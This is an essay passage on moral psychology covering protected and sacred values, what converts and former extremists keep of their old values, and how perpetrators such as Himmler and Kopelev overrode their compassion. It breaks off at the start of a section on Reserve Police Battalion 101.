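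Utilitarians instead say that they believe their principle because it explains so much so simply. Lerner and Leslie reply that a principle with exceptions is better if it fits more of our judgments. The two sides therefore disagree about how much weight to give simplicity.

### Consistent choices and simple principles

People who want a "coherent" morality may want their choices to be consistent with each other, or they may want to derive all their values from a few principles. Patricia Marino calls the second aim systematicity. Her *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* argues that the usual methods of seeking coherence include this aim from the start and are therefore biased against pluralists. She would require only "case consistency", which means judging cases alike unless they differ in a morally relevant way. Marino (2018) writes that coherence requires principled compromises among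 conflicting values but does not require giving up their plurality.

A simple formula shows how far apart the two aims are. Suppose that a woman scores her options by

*V* = *G* + 5*P* + 0.1*T*

where *G* is the good an option does, *P* is the number of promises it keeps and *T* is the number of old trees it spares. If she always picks the option with the highest *V*, her choices can never go round in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This remains true whatever the weights are. Changing 0.1 to zero would make her formula shorter, but it wouldn't make her choices any more consistent.

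The score *V* records how she ranks her options, but it doesn't explain why promises or trees matter, so using it doesn't make *V* her only value. The philosopher James Griffin made this point when he said that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value". Most people in the war experiment were consistent in this sense.

Systematicity is much more dangerous to minor values. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, it was the only thing that counted against the agent turning her isolated judgment into a second principle.

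Monists, who believe in a single basic value, reply that a list of values doesn't explain what makes them all values. Marino answers that if there are several, an explanation that mentions only one is false, however elegant. Her answer means that a person who gives up a harmless intuition just to shorten her list needs a reason to think the shorter list is more likely to be right, though it doesn't prove that there are several values.

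Case consistency can still challenge a narrow intuition. Suppose the man who protects one old tree cuts down an equally old oak behind his house without a qualm. He has to find a relevant difference between the two trees, start sparing old oaks too, or stop objecting to the first tree being cut down. He can widen the intuition instead of dropping it, and he never has to show that trees matter for the same reason as promises.

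A consistent person can also leave her minor values with almost no influence. Suppose the woman puts *G* strictly first and considers promises and trees only when two options do exactly the same amount of good. Her choices are as consistent as before, and she sincerely cares about old trees. But such ties hardly ever happen, and she will cut the trees down for the slightest gain in good.

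## Values people refuse to trade off

Suppose the woman who put doing good strictly ahead of protecting old trees reversed the order. She would then protect the trees in every conflict, however faint her concern for them. Philosophers call such a strict ordering lexical priority, because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only among words that share the first.

Many people say that they hold some of their values in roughly this way. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. In five studies, they found that the values people refused to trade also tended to have other features:

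- The amount makes no difference. Destroying a small forest seems as bad as destroying a large one.
- The duty is personal. Someone should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if another investor would buy them instead.
- People see honouring the value as a moral obligation.
- The thought of a trade makes them angry.
- They deny that anyone really needs to make the trade, often through wishful thinking.

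The forest examples come from *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, in which Baron and Leshner (2000) tested how firmly people hold such values.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) uses the term "sacred values" instead and defines them socially. A value is sacred if a moral community treats it as having infinite or transcendent significance and so refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. Sacred values need not be religious; racial equality, for example, is sacred to many people who have no religion.

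### A child's life and a million dollars

Tetlock and colleagues classify trade-offs by whether the values on each side are sacred or ordinary. A routine trade-off exchanges one ordinary good for another, as when someone pays to have a house cleaned. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

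In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who directs health care at a large hospital. In one version, Robert can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy who needs the only available liver just as badly. The stories also varied in what Robert decided and how long he took.

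In the taboo version, participants' outrage averaged 5.4 on a seven-point scale if Robert spent the money on the hospital's other needs, and 2.5 if he saved Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage was only 1.5 if he decided quickly, but about 3.4 if he thought about it for a long time. In the tragic version, participants were less outraged by a slow decision (3.2) than by a quick one (4.4).

Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that some comparisons damage the value itself. A mother who works out what price she would accept for her child has already failed as a mother, even if she turns the offer down. People who had only thought about such trades also seemed to want to make up for it. Liberal and conservative students were keener to campaign against the sale of adoption rights after reading a list of taboo trades (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 4.4).

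Reflection involves considering trade-offs, so a community that punishes people for hesitating over them also discourages reflection. A sacred value may therefore last partly because few people examine it. Communities also differ in which values they hold sacred. The sale of votes, organs and adoption rights outraged conservative, liberal and socialist students, but hardly bothered libertarians.

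### Offers that make things worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a great deal at stake, unlike Tetlock's participants, who had nothing at stake in Johnny's operation. The sample included 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

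All the participants opposed the compromises they were asked about, but only some ruled them out no matter how much their people would gain. Ginges and colleagues call these people moral absolutists. Of the settlers, 46% were absolutists about giving up part of the Land of Israel. Of the students, 54% were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of return.

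Each participant then responded to hypothetical peace deals in one of three versions. In the basic version of one deal shown to settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, a Palestinian state would be set up there, and Israel would take in no refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. In the third, the Palestinians would instead give up their claim to a right of return. This concession gained Israel nothing in practice, since the basic deal already kept the refugees out.

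As an economist would expect, the money made settlers who were not absolutists less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition. But it made absolutists angrier and more inclined to support violence. Palestinian absolutists reacted the same way, and in some deals the incentive that backfired was a life free of violence.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half. If 30% would otherwise have reacted this strongly, about 18% would after the concession. A Palestinian concession cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three quarters. Participants did not think the concessions made a deal more likely to work, so they weren't simply judging the deal a better bargain.

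Participants were reacting to hypothetical deals. The researchers also could not randomly assign people to be absolutists, so the absolutists may have differed from the others in how much they trusted the people making the offer. Later studies found similar effects elsewhere. *Religion, group threat and sacred values* (Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues, 2012) cites research on Indonesia, on disputes between Hindus and Muslims in India, and on Iran's nuclear programme. Atran's summary, published by the Library of Social Science (2016), adds Afghans to the list. Nearly all this work comes from Atran, Ginges, the psychologist Douglas Medin and their collaborators, so a replication by an independent team would be valuable.

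### "Strong opinions, weakly held"

Baron and Leshner suspected that many people declare a value absolute, or "protected", because they haven't thought of the exceptions. Someone who says that no benefit could justify destroying a rainforest may not have considered a cure for malaria. In one of their experiments, 63 people said whether actions such as causing the extinction of a fish species were unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Some of them then tried to imagine a benefit that would justify each action. Those who did this for half of the eight issues held protected values on 48% of those issues beforehand and 34% afterward. The share hardly changed on the other half, so thinking of an exception on one issue didn't make people look for exceptions on others.

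Of the 51 protected values that participants challenged in this way, 34 were still protected afterwards, including 16 for which the participant had just described an exception. Baron and Leshner's description of protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held" therefore fits only some of them. Even when a value is no longer absolute, it may still take a very large benefit to outweigh it. In that case, reflection has made it possible to override the value but has not discarded it.

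People also relax their refusal when harm is unlikely. In another experiment, 49 people imagined being officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might have a harmful side effect, such as driving a wild plant extinct. Some participants said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm, or was unacceptable even then. Baron and Leshner counted either answer as a protected value. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when its benefit was certain.

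| Chance of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

A protected value made people much more cautious at every level of risk, but they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases when the risk was lowest, at one in ten million. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may have treated that risk as zero. That can't be the whole explanation, because in a further experiment the amount of harm also mattered, about as much for protected values as for others.

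Whether people seem indifferent to amounts also depends on how researchers ask. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, reproduced this indifference with one method, but their other results called it into question. Bartels (2008) found that people's moral rules affected their judgment of a harmful choice when they considered it alone, but that they judged by the total harm when they saw the alternative beside it.

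Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a trade they would otherwise call taboo once someone presents it as routine or tragic. For example, Robert could say that the million dollars would save other patients, so that he is weighing lives against lives. Everyone could still say that a child's life has no price, but that value would now forbid less than before. This is closer to reinterpreting the value than to overriding it.

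Ritov and Baron (1999) found in *Protected values and omission bias* that some people would sacrifice a value more readily to prevent a loss than to make a gain. But Tanner and Medin (2004) found in *Protected Values*, an article on environmental choices, that describing outcomes positively or negatively made no difference to people with strong protected values, though it swayed people who had few.

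Differences in the stakes and in the kind of challenge may explain why the settlers held firm when offered a billion dollars a year, while Baron and Leshner's participants conceded exceptions after a few minutes' thought. Many of the settlers would have lost their homes, whereas the participants were mostly students answering questions about dolphins and forests. An offer from an adversary can also feel like a bribe, but the participants came up with the exceptions themselves.

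Even so, both sets of results suggest that people mainly refuse to trade a protected value for money or comfort, and will still weigh it against something of the same rank. Of the 33 exceptions that people described to their protected values, 20 exchanged like for like, such as one species for several others, though earlier questions in the experiment may have suggested this idea. Absolutists in the West Bank and Gaza softened when the other side gave up something it held sacred. Most participants in the war dilemma also weighed the lives of soldiers against those of civilians.

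### What an absolute rule would demand

Taken literally, refusing to trade something at any price could mean that it has infinite value. But if one forest had infinite value, two forests would be worth no more than one, and a 1% chance of saving a forest would be worth as much as saving it for certain. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is coherent. A lexical rule avoids these results because it can rank any forest above any sum of money while still ranking two forests above one, and a good chance of saving a forest above a poor one.

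Risk is a worse problem for lexical rules. Suppose the man with the old tree always picks the option with the lowest chance of destroying it, and considers everything else only to break ties. If driving to work past the tree carries a one in ten million chance that he will crash into it and kill it, he must take a much longer road that avoids it every day, even if he loses his job for being late. Almost anything he does could slightly change the tree's chance of survival, so the rule would soon determine nearly all his choices.

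Someone who says he would never give up a particular tree could decide to ignore any risk to it below one in a million. But he could then take a risk of nine in ten million as often as he liked, and after a million times the tree would have only about a 41% chance of surviving. Baron and Leshner make a similar point about public policy, where officials repeat the same decision many times. People who approve each tiny risk separately may end up losing what they said they would never give up.

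A second lexical rule would conflict with the first. If the man also put keeping his promises ahead of everything else, and could save the tree only by breaking a promise, he would have to decide which rule came first, and the other would no longer be absolute.

When Baron and Leshner's participants had to choose between cuts to two government programmes that they had protected, in about two thirds of cases they didn't think it would be immoral to cut either one to spare the other. In 23% of cases they said that choices like this can always be avoided, compared with 12% when neither programme was protected. Protected values may therefore seem firm partly because people believe they will never have to choose.

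Rules about a person's own actions conflict much less often. The man can obey "never cut down an old tree", "never lie" and "never steal" all at once by doing nothing. Baron and Spranca think protected values come from such rules, which would also explain why the amount of harm seems not to matter. But such a rule protects the tree only from him. He needn't water it in a drought or stop a neighbour from felling it.

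Research is divided on how protected values, which people refuse to trade off, affect willingness to act. In Baron and Leshner's experiments, people with more protected values were less willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one of the same kind, such as letting two species die out to save twenty. Tanner and Medin found instead that protected values more often went with a duty to act than with a prohibition on acting.

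### How a preference becomes sacred

A lexical rule would protect a minor intuition just as well as a major one, because the strength of the feeling wouldn't matter. The difficulty is getting such a rule. Sheikh and colleagues propose that groups make ordinary preferences sacred by bringing them into religious rituals, especially when another group threatens them. Even something as mundane as salt can become sacred, as Gandhi showed in his campaign against British rule.

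The evidence that religious ritual helps make values sacred is suggestive but weak. Among 334 Americans, those who prayed and worshipped more often held slightly more sacred values (a correlation of 0.10). In a second study, 56 people in New York said which of their positions on 20 issues they would not give up for any sum. Those who were first asked about their religious practice named about 16, while the others named 13.5. A third study followed 600 young Palestinians for several years. Ritual was more closely linked to absolutism about East Jerusalem and the right of return among those who felt that Palestinians were in danger, but its link to refusing to recognise Israel was no stronger in that group.

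Participants in the first study refused to switch sides for money on an average of 22 out of 31 statements, which included religious beliefs and a preference for Macs or PCs. The money was hypothetical, so this measure probably counts some values that people would actually sell. But Sheikh and colleagues point out that in earlier research, these refusals strongly predicted whether people would auction off a value for real money.

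Feeling threatened may not be enough by itself to make a value sacred. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, had 38 young Moroccan men in Spain play an online ball game in which the other players either included them or left them out. Being left out made the men more willing to fight for values that weren't sacred to them. But when the researchers rechecked six of these values, the excluded men now treated an average of 1.5 as sacred and the included men 1.3, a difference that could easily be chance. The game lasted about two minutes, and the researchers had picked men who said they would support violence. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review, cautions that findings from people chosen for their extremism may not apply to others.

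If Sheikh and colleagues are right, what happens to the man's intuition depends more on his neighbours than on how strongly he feels it. If a village held its festivals under the tree and a road company then wanted to cut it down, the villagers might well come to refuse any price, including those who had never cared much about trees. But a feeling that only one man has isn't part of any ritual, and nobody will be outraged if he starts to bargain over it. Researchers have mostly studied preferences that whole groups already share, so there is little evidence on whether a faint private intuition can become protected without a group's help.

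Values can also stop being sacred, though Sheikh and colleagues wrote in 2012 that nobody yet knew how. Later research offers only a partial clue. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) describes a study of inmates in 35 Spanish prisons who had served nearly five years on average. Gang members reported that honour had become less central to who they were since their sentencing. Convicted jihadists reported no such decline in their attachment to their religion, although the prisons had separated both groups from their comrades.

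## What converts and radicals keep of their old values

The jihadists in Spanish prisons stayed attached to their religion after losing their comrades. Other people replace their whole outlook, which puts all their old intuitions at risk at once, including ones that nobody has argued against.

### People who leave a religion

In *Religious residue* (2021), the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues compared former believers with current believers and people who had never been religious. They used "religious residue" to mean the thoughts, feelings and habits that remain after someone stops identifying as religious.

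*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) reports three studies. In the first, 3,071 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their faith, how helpful they were, and whether they wanted everyone in a group to do well. Current believers scored highest, former believers next and the never religious lowest.

In the second study, 1,626 people could give part of their pay to Save the Children and offer a few extra minutes for another survey. Former believers gave more money than the never religious, but less than current believers. Among those who offered time, only current believers offered more than the other groups. Young points out that participants had answered questions about religion first, which may have prompted believers and former believers to be generous.

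The third study used records of 31,604 New Zealanders. Volunteers who lost their religion were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. But most volunteers probably continue from year to year whatever they believe, so this result means little without knowing how often volunteers who kept their faith stopped volunteering.

*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) found the same order for concerns such as care, loyalty, authority and purity in three further samples of 312, 957 and 2,071 people. Two of the researchers write in *Faith still shapes morals and values*, an article in The Conversation, that over time former believers become more like people who were never religious.

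*Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026) looked for lasting traces of religion in former believers and found none. The 1,304 American adults surveyed gave similar answers about family loyalty, bravery and deference whether they were current believers, former believers or never religious. Since believers didn't differ from the never religious on these values, former believers had no difference to preserve. Believers did differ in spiritual well-being, but former believers resembled the never religious there too. However, only 20% of the former believers said they had once been deeply committed, and some of the others may have had little to keep.

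### Which values last

Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020), in *Personality and values of deconverts*, compared 126 Belgian residents who grew up religious and still believed in God, 123 who grew up religious but no longer believed, and 123 who neither grew up religious nor believed in God. The table shows their average scores. The last column, calculated separately, shows how much of the gap between believers and the never religious remains among former believers.

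| Value | Believers | Former believers | Never religious | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition (1–6) | 3.66 | 2.36 | 2.25 | 8% |
| Conformity (1–6) | 3.50 | 3.05 | 2.94 | 20% |
| Importance of spirituality (1–7) | 5.77 | 4.10 | 3.50 | 26% |
| Benevolence (1–6) | 5.31 | 5.23 | 5.12 | 58% |

Former believers had almost entirely given up tradition, scoring about 1.4 standard deviations below believers. They seem to have kept more of their benevolence, meaning care for the people close to them. But the groups differed little in benevolence overall, and former believers did not differ reliably from either of the other two groups. The better evidence is that a religious upbringing predicted slightly higher benevolence after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and current belief.

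An American study that followed teenagers into their twenties found nearly the opposite. Those who left religion remained more attached to security, conformity and tradition than people who had never been religious, but their benevolence was not reliably higher. *‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021) reports that this was clearest among former evangelicals. Former believers also valued pleasure, achievement and independence more than the never religious did, perhaps because these were new freedoms.

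The American leavers were younger and had left more recently, and many came from stricter churches. Any of these differences might explain the conflict, but nobody has tested whether they do. Together, the two studies give no reason to think that kindness generally outlasts obedience, or the reverse.

A weakness of all these comparisons is that people who later leave a religion may have been lukewarm from the start. They would then score between the other two groups without having kept any of their old values.

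### Following people before and after

Hui, Cheung and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological changes during faith exit*, surveyed 632 Chinese Protestants, of whom 188 left their faith within three years. Before leaving, those who left already had beliefs and values more like those of nonbelievers. Over the three years, their values changed much as the values of those who stayed did, except that they came to care more about excitement. Hui and colleagues conclude that the important changes may have begun long before the exit. Some of those who left may never have fully shared their church's values.

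The same team studied movement in the other direction. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion* followed 455 non-Christians, mostly young adults from Hong Kong and Macau. After three years, 46 had become Protestants. The researchers compared them with 92 people who had been Christian throughout and 92 who had remained non-Christian.

Benevolence rose among the converts and fell in both other groups. Converts also came to care more about tradition, and their interest in achievement fell more than the others' did. These effects were modest. The difference between the groups accounted for about 4% to 6% of the variation in how much people changed (partial η² of 0.04 to 0.06). On five of the ten values, including pleasure, security and concern for all people, converts changed no differently from the others, although a sample of 46 is too small to detect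 slight differences. Their personalities didn't change differently either.

Converts were also as likely as before to think that fate determines events and that people can alter it by magical means, although most churches reject this belief. Hui and colleagues suggest that the belief is so closely connected to others that it takes much longer to change. If so, people can keep an idea that contradicts their new outlook because it is connected to their other beliefs.

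A larger study had similar results. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023) used eleven waves of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, including 181 who converted to Christianity and 450 who left it. Their personalities generally changed little, and most of the changes were in religious belief and practice.

Feelings can also outlast a belief. In *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents*, one teenager recalled that the thought of going to hell for leaving the church "stuck with me and was terrifying". But someone who has only begun to leave may still half believe in hell, so this fear may not have outlasted the belief.

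These studies measured broad values such as benevolence, and none measured minor intuitions, such as the hesitation a lapsed Catholic might still feel about throwing away a rosary.

### When one need crowds out the others

People who join violent groups seem to change more drastically, since some of them do things that would once have horrified them. In *On the psychology of extremism*, Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2020) explain this as "motivational imbalance". Most people try to satisfy several basic needs at once, and each need limits what they will do for the others. A man who wants admiration may dream of heroism in battle, but he also wants to stay alive. In an extremist, one need becomes so dominant that the others no longer limit what he will do to satisfy it.

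*To the Fringe and Back*, by Kruglanski, Jasko and colleagues, applies the theory to extreme diets, dangerous sports, addictions and lives of extreme self-sacrifice such as Mother Teresa's, as well as to terrorism. They think the dominant need in violent extremism is for significance, the desire to matter and to have other people's respect. Humiliation or the prospect of glory can arouse this need. An ideology then presents violence as the way to satisfy it, and a circle of friends confirms the ideology and rewards those who act on it.

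This differs from reflection, in which a person considers both sides and decides that one matters more. Suppose a young man gives respect a weight of 10 and not hurting strangers a weight of 30. After a humiliation, his need for respect doubles to 20. If he only weighed the two, he would still refuse to join an attack. But if the stronger need also cuts the influence of his concern for strangers to a fifth, that concern counts for only 6, and he joins without having found any reason to think that strangers matter less.

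If his need for respect later falls back to 10, his concern for strangers should return to 30 without anyone having to argue for it, and he should be appalled by what he did. If he had lost the concern altogether, he would have to acquire it again. While the concern is suppressed, an observer may be unable to tell whether he has lost it. An overridden intuition can normally be distinguished from a discarded one by easy cases, where he could spare a stranger without giving anything up. But a man whose concern is completely suppressed wouldn't spare the stranger even then.

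Kruglanski and colleagues describe several ways that extremists can return to moderation. The dominant need may weaken, other needs may grow stronger, or the person may realise that violence isn't bringing him respect. Some foreign recruits to the Islamic State, for instance, ended up cleaning toilets. Support for violent struggle also fell among former members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army, and Kruglanski and colleagues attribute this partly to the army's defeat by Sri Lanka in 2009. But almost any departure from a violent group fits at least one of these descriptions, so people leaving does little to confirm the theory. The theory also makes a more distinctive prediction, that the concerns a person suppressed will return.

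### Suppressed or lost

Case studies cited by Kruglanski and colleagues partly support this. As extremists reach their thirties, many begin to miss having a career, a family and a safe place to live, and some feel overwhelming guilt about the harm they caused. Only the guilt is evidence about moral concerns, because someone can want a safe home and a family without caring about the people they harmed.

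To show that extremists had a moral concern all along, we need evidence about the time when they were still active. Windisch, Simi and colleagues (2018) interviewed 89 former American white supremacists about their violence and found that they had used strategies to overcome emotional obstacles to it. People who felt nothing for their victims would have had less to overcome. In 1995, an anti-government extremist killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism* reports that some extremists had moral misgivings after watching television coverage of the casualties, apparently without anyone having to persuade them that the victims mattered.

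However, Windisch and colleagues found that habitual violence made people callous. Suppressing a concern for long enough may therefore destroy it, or at least leave it much weaker. Their interviews can't show how long this takes or whether it is reversible.

People who leave a radical movement don't simply go back to being who they were. Simi, Blee and colleagues (2017), in *Addicted to Hate*, found that many of the former white supremacists they interviewed still had unwanted racist thoughts, feelings and bodily reactions. Some described themselves as addicts. Feelings acquired in a movement can evidently be as hard to lose as those from childhood, even after a person has rejected the ideology.

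### The same value with a new object

Converts and radicals can also keep an old value while changing whom it covers or what it requires. The apostle Paul, who persecuted the first Christians before joining them, left some of the earliest first-person evidence. In his Letter to the Galatians, he says that he had been exceptionally zealous for the traditions of his ancestors. He kept the idea of belonging to Abraham's family, but now held that it included anyone who belonged to Christ. He also remained attached to his own people. In the Letter to the Romans, he grieves for them and says he could wish to be cut off from Christ for their sake.

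Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, an extreme but nonviolent church that her grandfather founded and that is notorious for picketing soldiers' funerals with signs about God's hatred of gay people. In her memoir *Unfollow* (2019), she explains that its members believed they were obeying the command to love their neighbours. They relied on the instruction in Leviticus to rebuke a neighbour who sins, and concluded that the kindest thing they could do for strangers was to warn them about hell. They still saw compassion as a duty, but they thought it required them to shout at mourners.

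Megan Phelps-Roper still felt ordinary compassion while she belonged to the Westboro Baptist Church. She told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that a photograph of a starving Somali child had made her cry, while her mother wrote a post thanking God for the famine. She also described how a Jewish blogger had questioned a sign demanding the death penalty for gay people, pointing out that sinners could never repent if the state executed them. She couldn't answer this and stopped holding the sign, though she stayed in the church until 2012. Since leaving, she has encouraged people to keep talking to those they think are badly wrong, but to ask questions and assume good intentions. She seems to have kept the duty to correct her neighbours but changed, for a second time, how she carries it out.

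### Memory and company

Nearly everything known about the inner lives of former extremists comes from what they say afterwards, and such memories may be unreliable. In research that Hui and colleagues cite, religious converts and their acquaintances remembered large improvements in the converts' personalities, but the three-year study, which measured people beforehand, found no improvement unique to converts. Former white supremacists may similarly exaggerate how much they changed, or remember more compassion than they felt. Calling their past hatred an addiction may also make it easier for them to live with.

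Samples of former members are also selective. People who lost their compassion may be less likely to leave, so studies that interview only those who left may rarely include them. These studies show that concern for others can survive years in a violent group, but not how often it does.

A person's own reflection is also hard to separate from the influence of the people around him. Kruglanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less guilt about a violent act when others approved of it than when people important to them questioned it. A man who feels guilty after leaving a gang may therefore be recovering an old concern or responding to new friends' shock at his past. DeMichele, Simi and Blee (2025), in *Becoming an Ex-Extremist*, found that guilt, shame and embarrassment motivated former extremists to change, and embarrassment depends heavily on who is watching. Within the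 same few years, Phelps-Roper was losing arguments, making friends outside the church and watching new elders push her mother aside.

Programmes for reforming extremists deliberately combine these influences. Saudi Arabia's programme has clerics argue with detainees about Islam, provides job training, and makes families responsible for them after release. A graduate who now rejects violence may have accepted the clerics' arguments, or he may mainly want to keep his job and his family's trust.

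## Ideologies of mass killing and the compassion they overrode

The Saudi detainees had accepted a doctrine that allowed them to kill. People who act on such a doctrine usually have to override ordinary pity. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) examines this conflict by comparing two men and a boy who each have a "bad morality", meaning principles that Bennett and his readers deeply disapprove of.

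Bennett uses "sympathy" to mean any fellow feeling, such as pity for a lonely person or reluctance to do something that will hurt someone. It is a feeling, not a moral judgment, and sometimes it is right to act against it, as when a mother has to hand her screaming child to a doctor.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn has grown up in Missouri among people who treat slaves like any other property. He helps his friend Jim, a slave, escape down the Mississippi. As they near the place where Jim will be legally free, Huck realises that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never did him any harm. Jim then says that if he can't buy his children out of slavery he will steal them, which shocks Huck even more. Huck paddles off to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth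 but can't, and says the man is white.

Huck thinks he was too weak to do right. Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck considers favor turning Jim in. It never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person, or that friendship gives Jim a claim on him. Jim's words just make him feel sick. His sympathy is strong, but nothing in his moral views supports it. If he had worked harder to make his views fit together, he might well have sent Jim back into slavery.

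Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, did the reverse. When Felix Kersten, who treated him for stomach pains, objected to the plan to destroy the Jews, Himmler replied that it would be a great burden for him. He later boasted that his men had carried out the killings without becoming heartless or so soft that they broke down. Bennett concludes that Himmler kept his human sympathies, acted against them on principle, and suffered nausea and stomach convulsions as a result.

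Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, seems to have felt no conflict. He believed that sinners deserve eternal torture and that the saints in heaven will enjoy their happiness more for watching it. He argued that the saints will feel no pity because they will know that God feels none. Edwards tortured nobody, but Bennett considers his morality even worse than Himmler's. On Bennett's account, Himmler overrode his sympathy, while Edwards had either discarded his or never had much.

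### One Jew each

Himmler gave his fullest account of these feelings on 4 October 1943, in the town hall of Posen (now Poznań, Poland). The Holocaust Historical Society's *Himmler's Speech at Posen* reports that he spoke to twelve senior SS and police leaders and over a hundred other SS officials, and that a transcript and a partial recording survive.

In the speech, Himmler mocked party members who readily agreed that the Jews must be exterminated. He said that 80 million good Germans then each wanted to spare one decent Jew, insisting that all the others were swine but this one was first-rate. He added that nobody who talked this way had seen the killing or been through it, whereas most of his listeners knew what it was to see a hundred corpses lying together, or a thousand.

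The remark was a sneer and doesn't show how common such requests were, but his listeners would hardly have understood it if they had never heard one. An attachment of this kind is minor because it covers a single person and conflicts with what its holder says about everyone else in the group. Himmler treated these attachments as a real and predictable weakness that his men had to overrule.

Germany had only about half a million Jews in 1933. If one German in a hundred had insisted on an exception, and no two had chosen the same person, the exceptions would have covered every Jew in the country. Sparing one neighbour would have used almost none of the state's resources, but Himmler saw even a single exception as a threat to the whole policy. A doctrine can therefore lead people to override a weak attachment without weakening it further, by making the consequences of acting on it seem serious.

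Bennett may give Himmler too much credit for sympathy. In the same speech, Himmler said that if ten thousand Russian women collapsed while digging a ditch, he cared only about whether the ditch was finished. The History Place's *Audio Excerpts from the speech given by Heinrich Himmler* includes his warning against extending German kindheartedness to other peoples. He said SS men must be decent to "members of our blood and to no one else". When he praised his men for remaining decent, he may have meant only that they still treated one another well. In that case, he had reinterpreted decency to exclude the victims. Himmler's stomach trouble is also poor evidence of pity, because Kersten began treating him for it in 1939, before the mass murder of the Jews began.

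### Taking grain from hungry peasants

Lev Kopelev left a much more convincing record of a believer arguing down his own pity. In the winter of 1932–33 he was a 20-year-old communist from Kharkiv, helping to take grain from Ukrainian villages. About 4 million people starved to death, according to History News Network's *Once More in Ukraine, Dehumanization Precursor to Mass Murder*. In *The Education of a True Believer*, Kopelev (1980) compares his communism to a religion, with the party as its church and Stalin as its infallible high priest. Production figures had an almost magical power over him, and he felt joy when a factory began making 120 tractors a day.

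The Russian edition of the memoir, *И сотворил себе кумира* ("And I made myself an idol"; Kopelev, 2010), describes the searches in detail. When a family failed to deliver its quota, a brigade took its grain and animals, and sometimes all its food. Kopelev's job was to list what they took. Women clung to the sacks and howled that their children would go hungry, and he could hear the children screaming. He found it agonising to watch and worse to take part, but standing idle was harder than trying to persuade someone. So he also persuaded himself, saying that he mustn't give in to pity because he was doing his revolutionary duty and getting bread for the socialist fatherland.

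He also used pity as an argument, asking one weeping woman to imagine the mothers in the cities who had nothing to feed their children. He still treated the suffering of mothers and children as important, but he set the hunger he could see against a greater hunger he had to imagine.

History News Network states that the activists felt no guilt at the time. This is compatible with Kopelev's agony, because people can suffer over acts they believe are right, as the army medic does when she amputates a leg. Viktor Kravchenko, another former activist quoted in the article, recalled half-closing his eyes and his mind to spare himself. His brigade spoke of the "kulak menace", kulak being the Soviet word for a supposedly rich peasant, and so avoided thinking about the people whose food they were taking.

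Kopelev found arguments in newspapers and books, but people he admired convinced him more. One was Bubyr, the chairman of the village council, who was dying of tuberculosis and had turned down three months in a Crimean sanatorium to keep collecting grain. During one search, Bubyr seized a young woman by the throat because she was trying to swallow a piece of paper. Kopelev, who took her for a spy with a secret report, held her arm, but the paper was a medical certificate for an abortion. Kopelev soon felt sick with shame and was still ashamed when he wrote about it decades later.

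Kopelev did once refuse to print a bulletin celebrating a regional party leader's confiscation of seed grain from collective farms that had already exceeded their quotas. When a colleague objected, he still looked to the doctrine for justification, mainly citing articles in which Stalin had criticised local officials for going too far.

Kopelev's pity also conflicted with false beliefs about the facts. Some peasants had hidden grain, which made it easier to believe that the rest were lying. Someone with his principles who knew that the seizures would starve millions would have had strong reason to oppose them. His case therefore differs from Smart's, since Smart accepted a terrible conclusion about a sheriff with the facts stipulated.

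### The offer at Józefów

The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 had no comparable faith to sustain them. They were about 500 reservists, mostly working-class men from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs their first massacre from West German investigators' interrogations of 210 former members.

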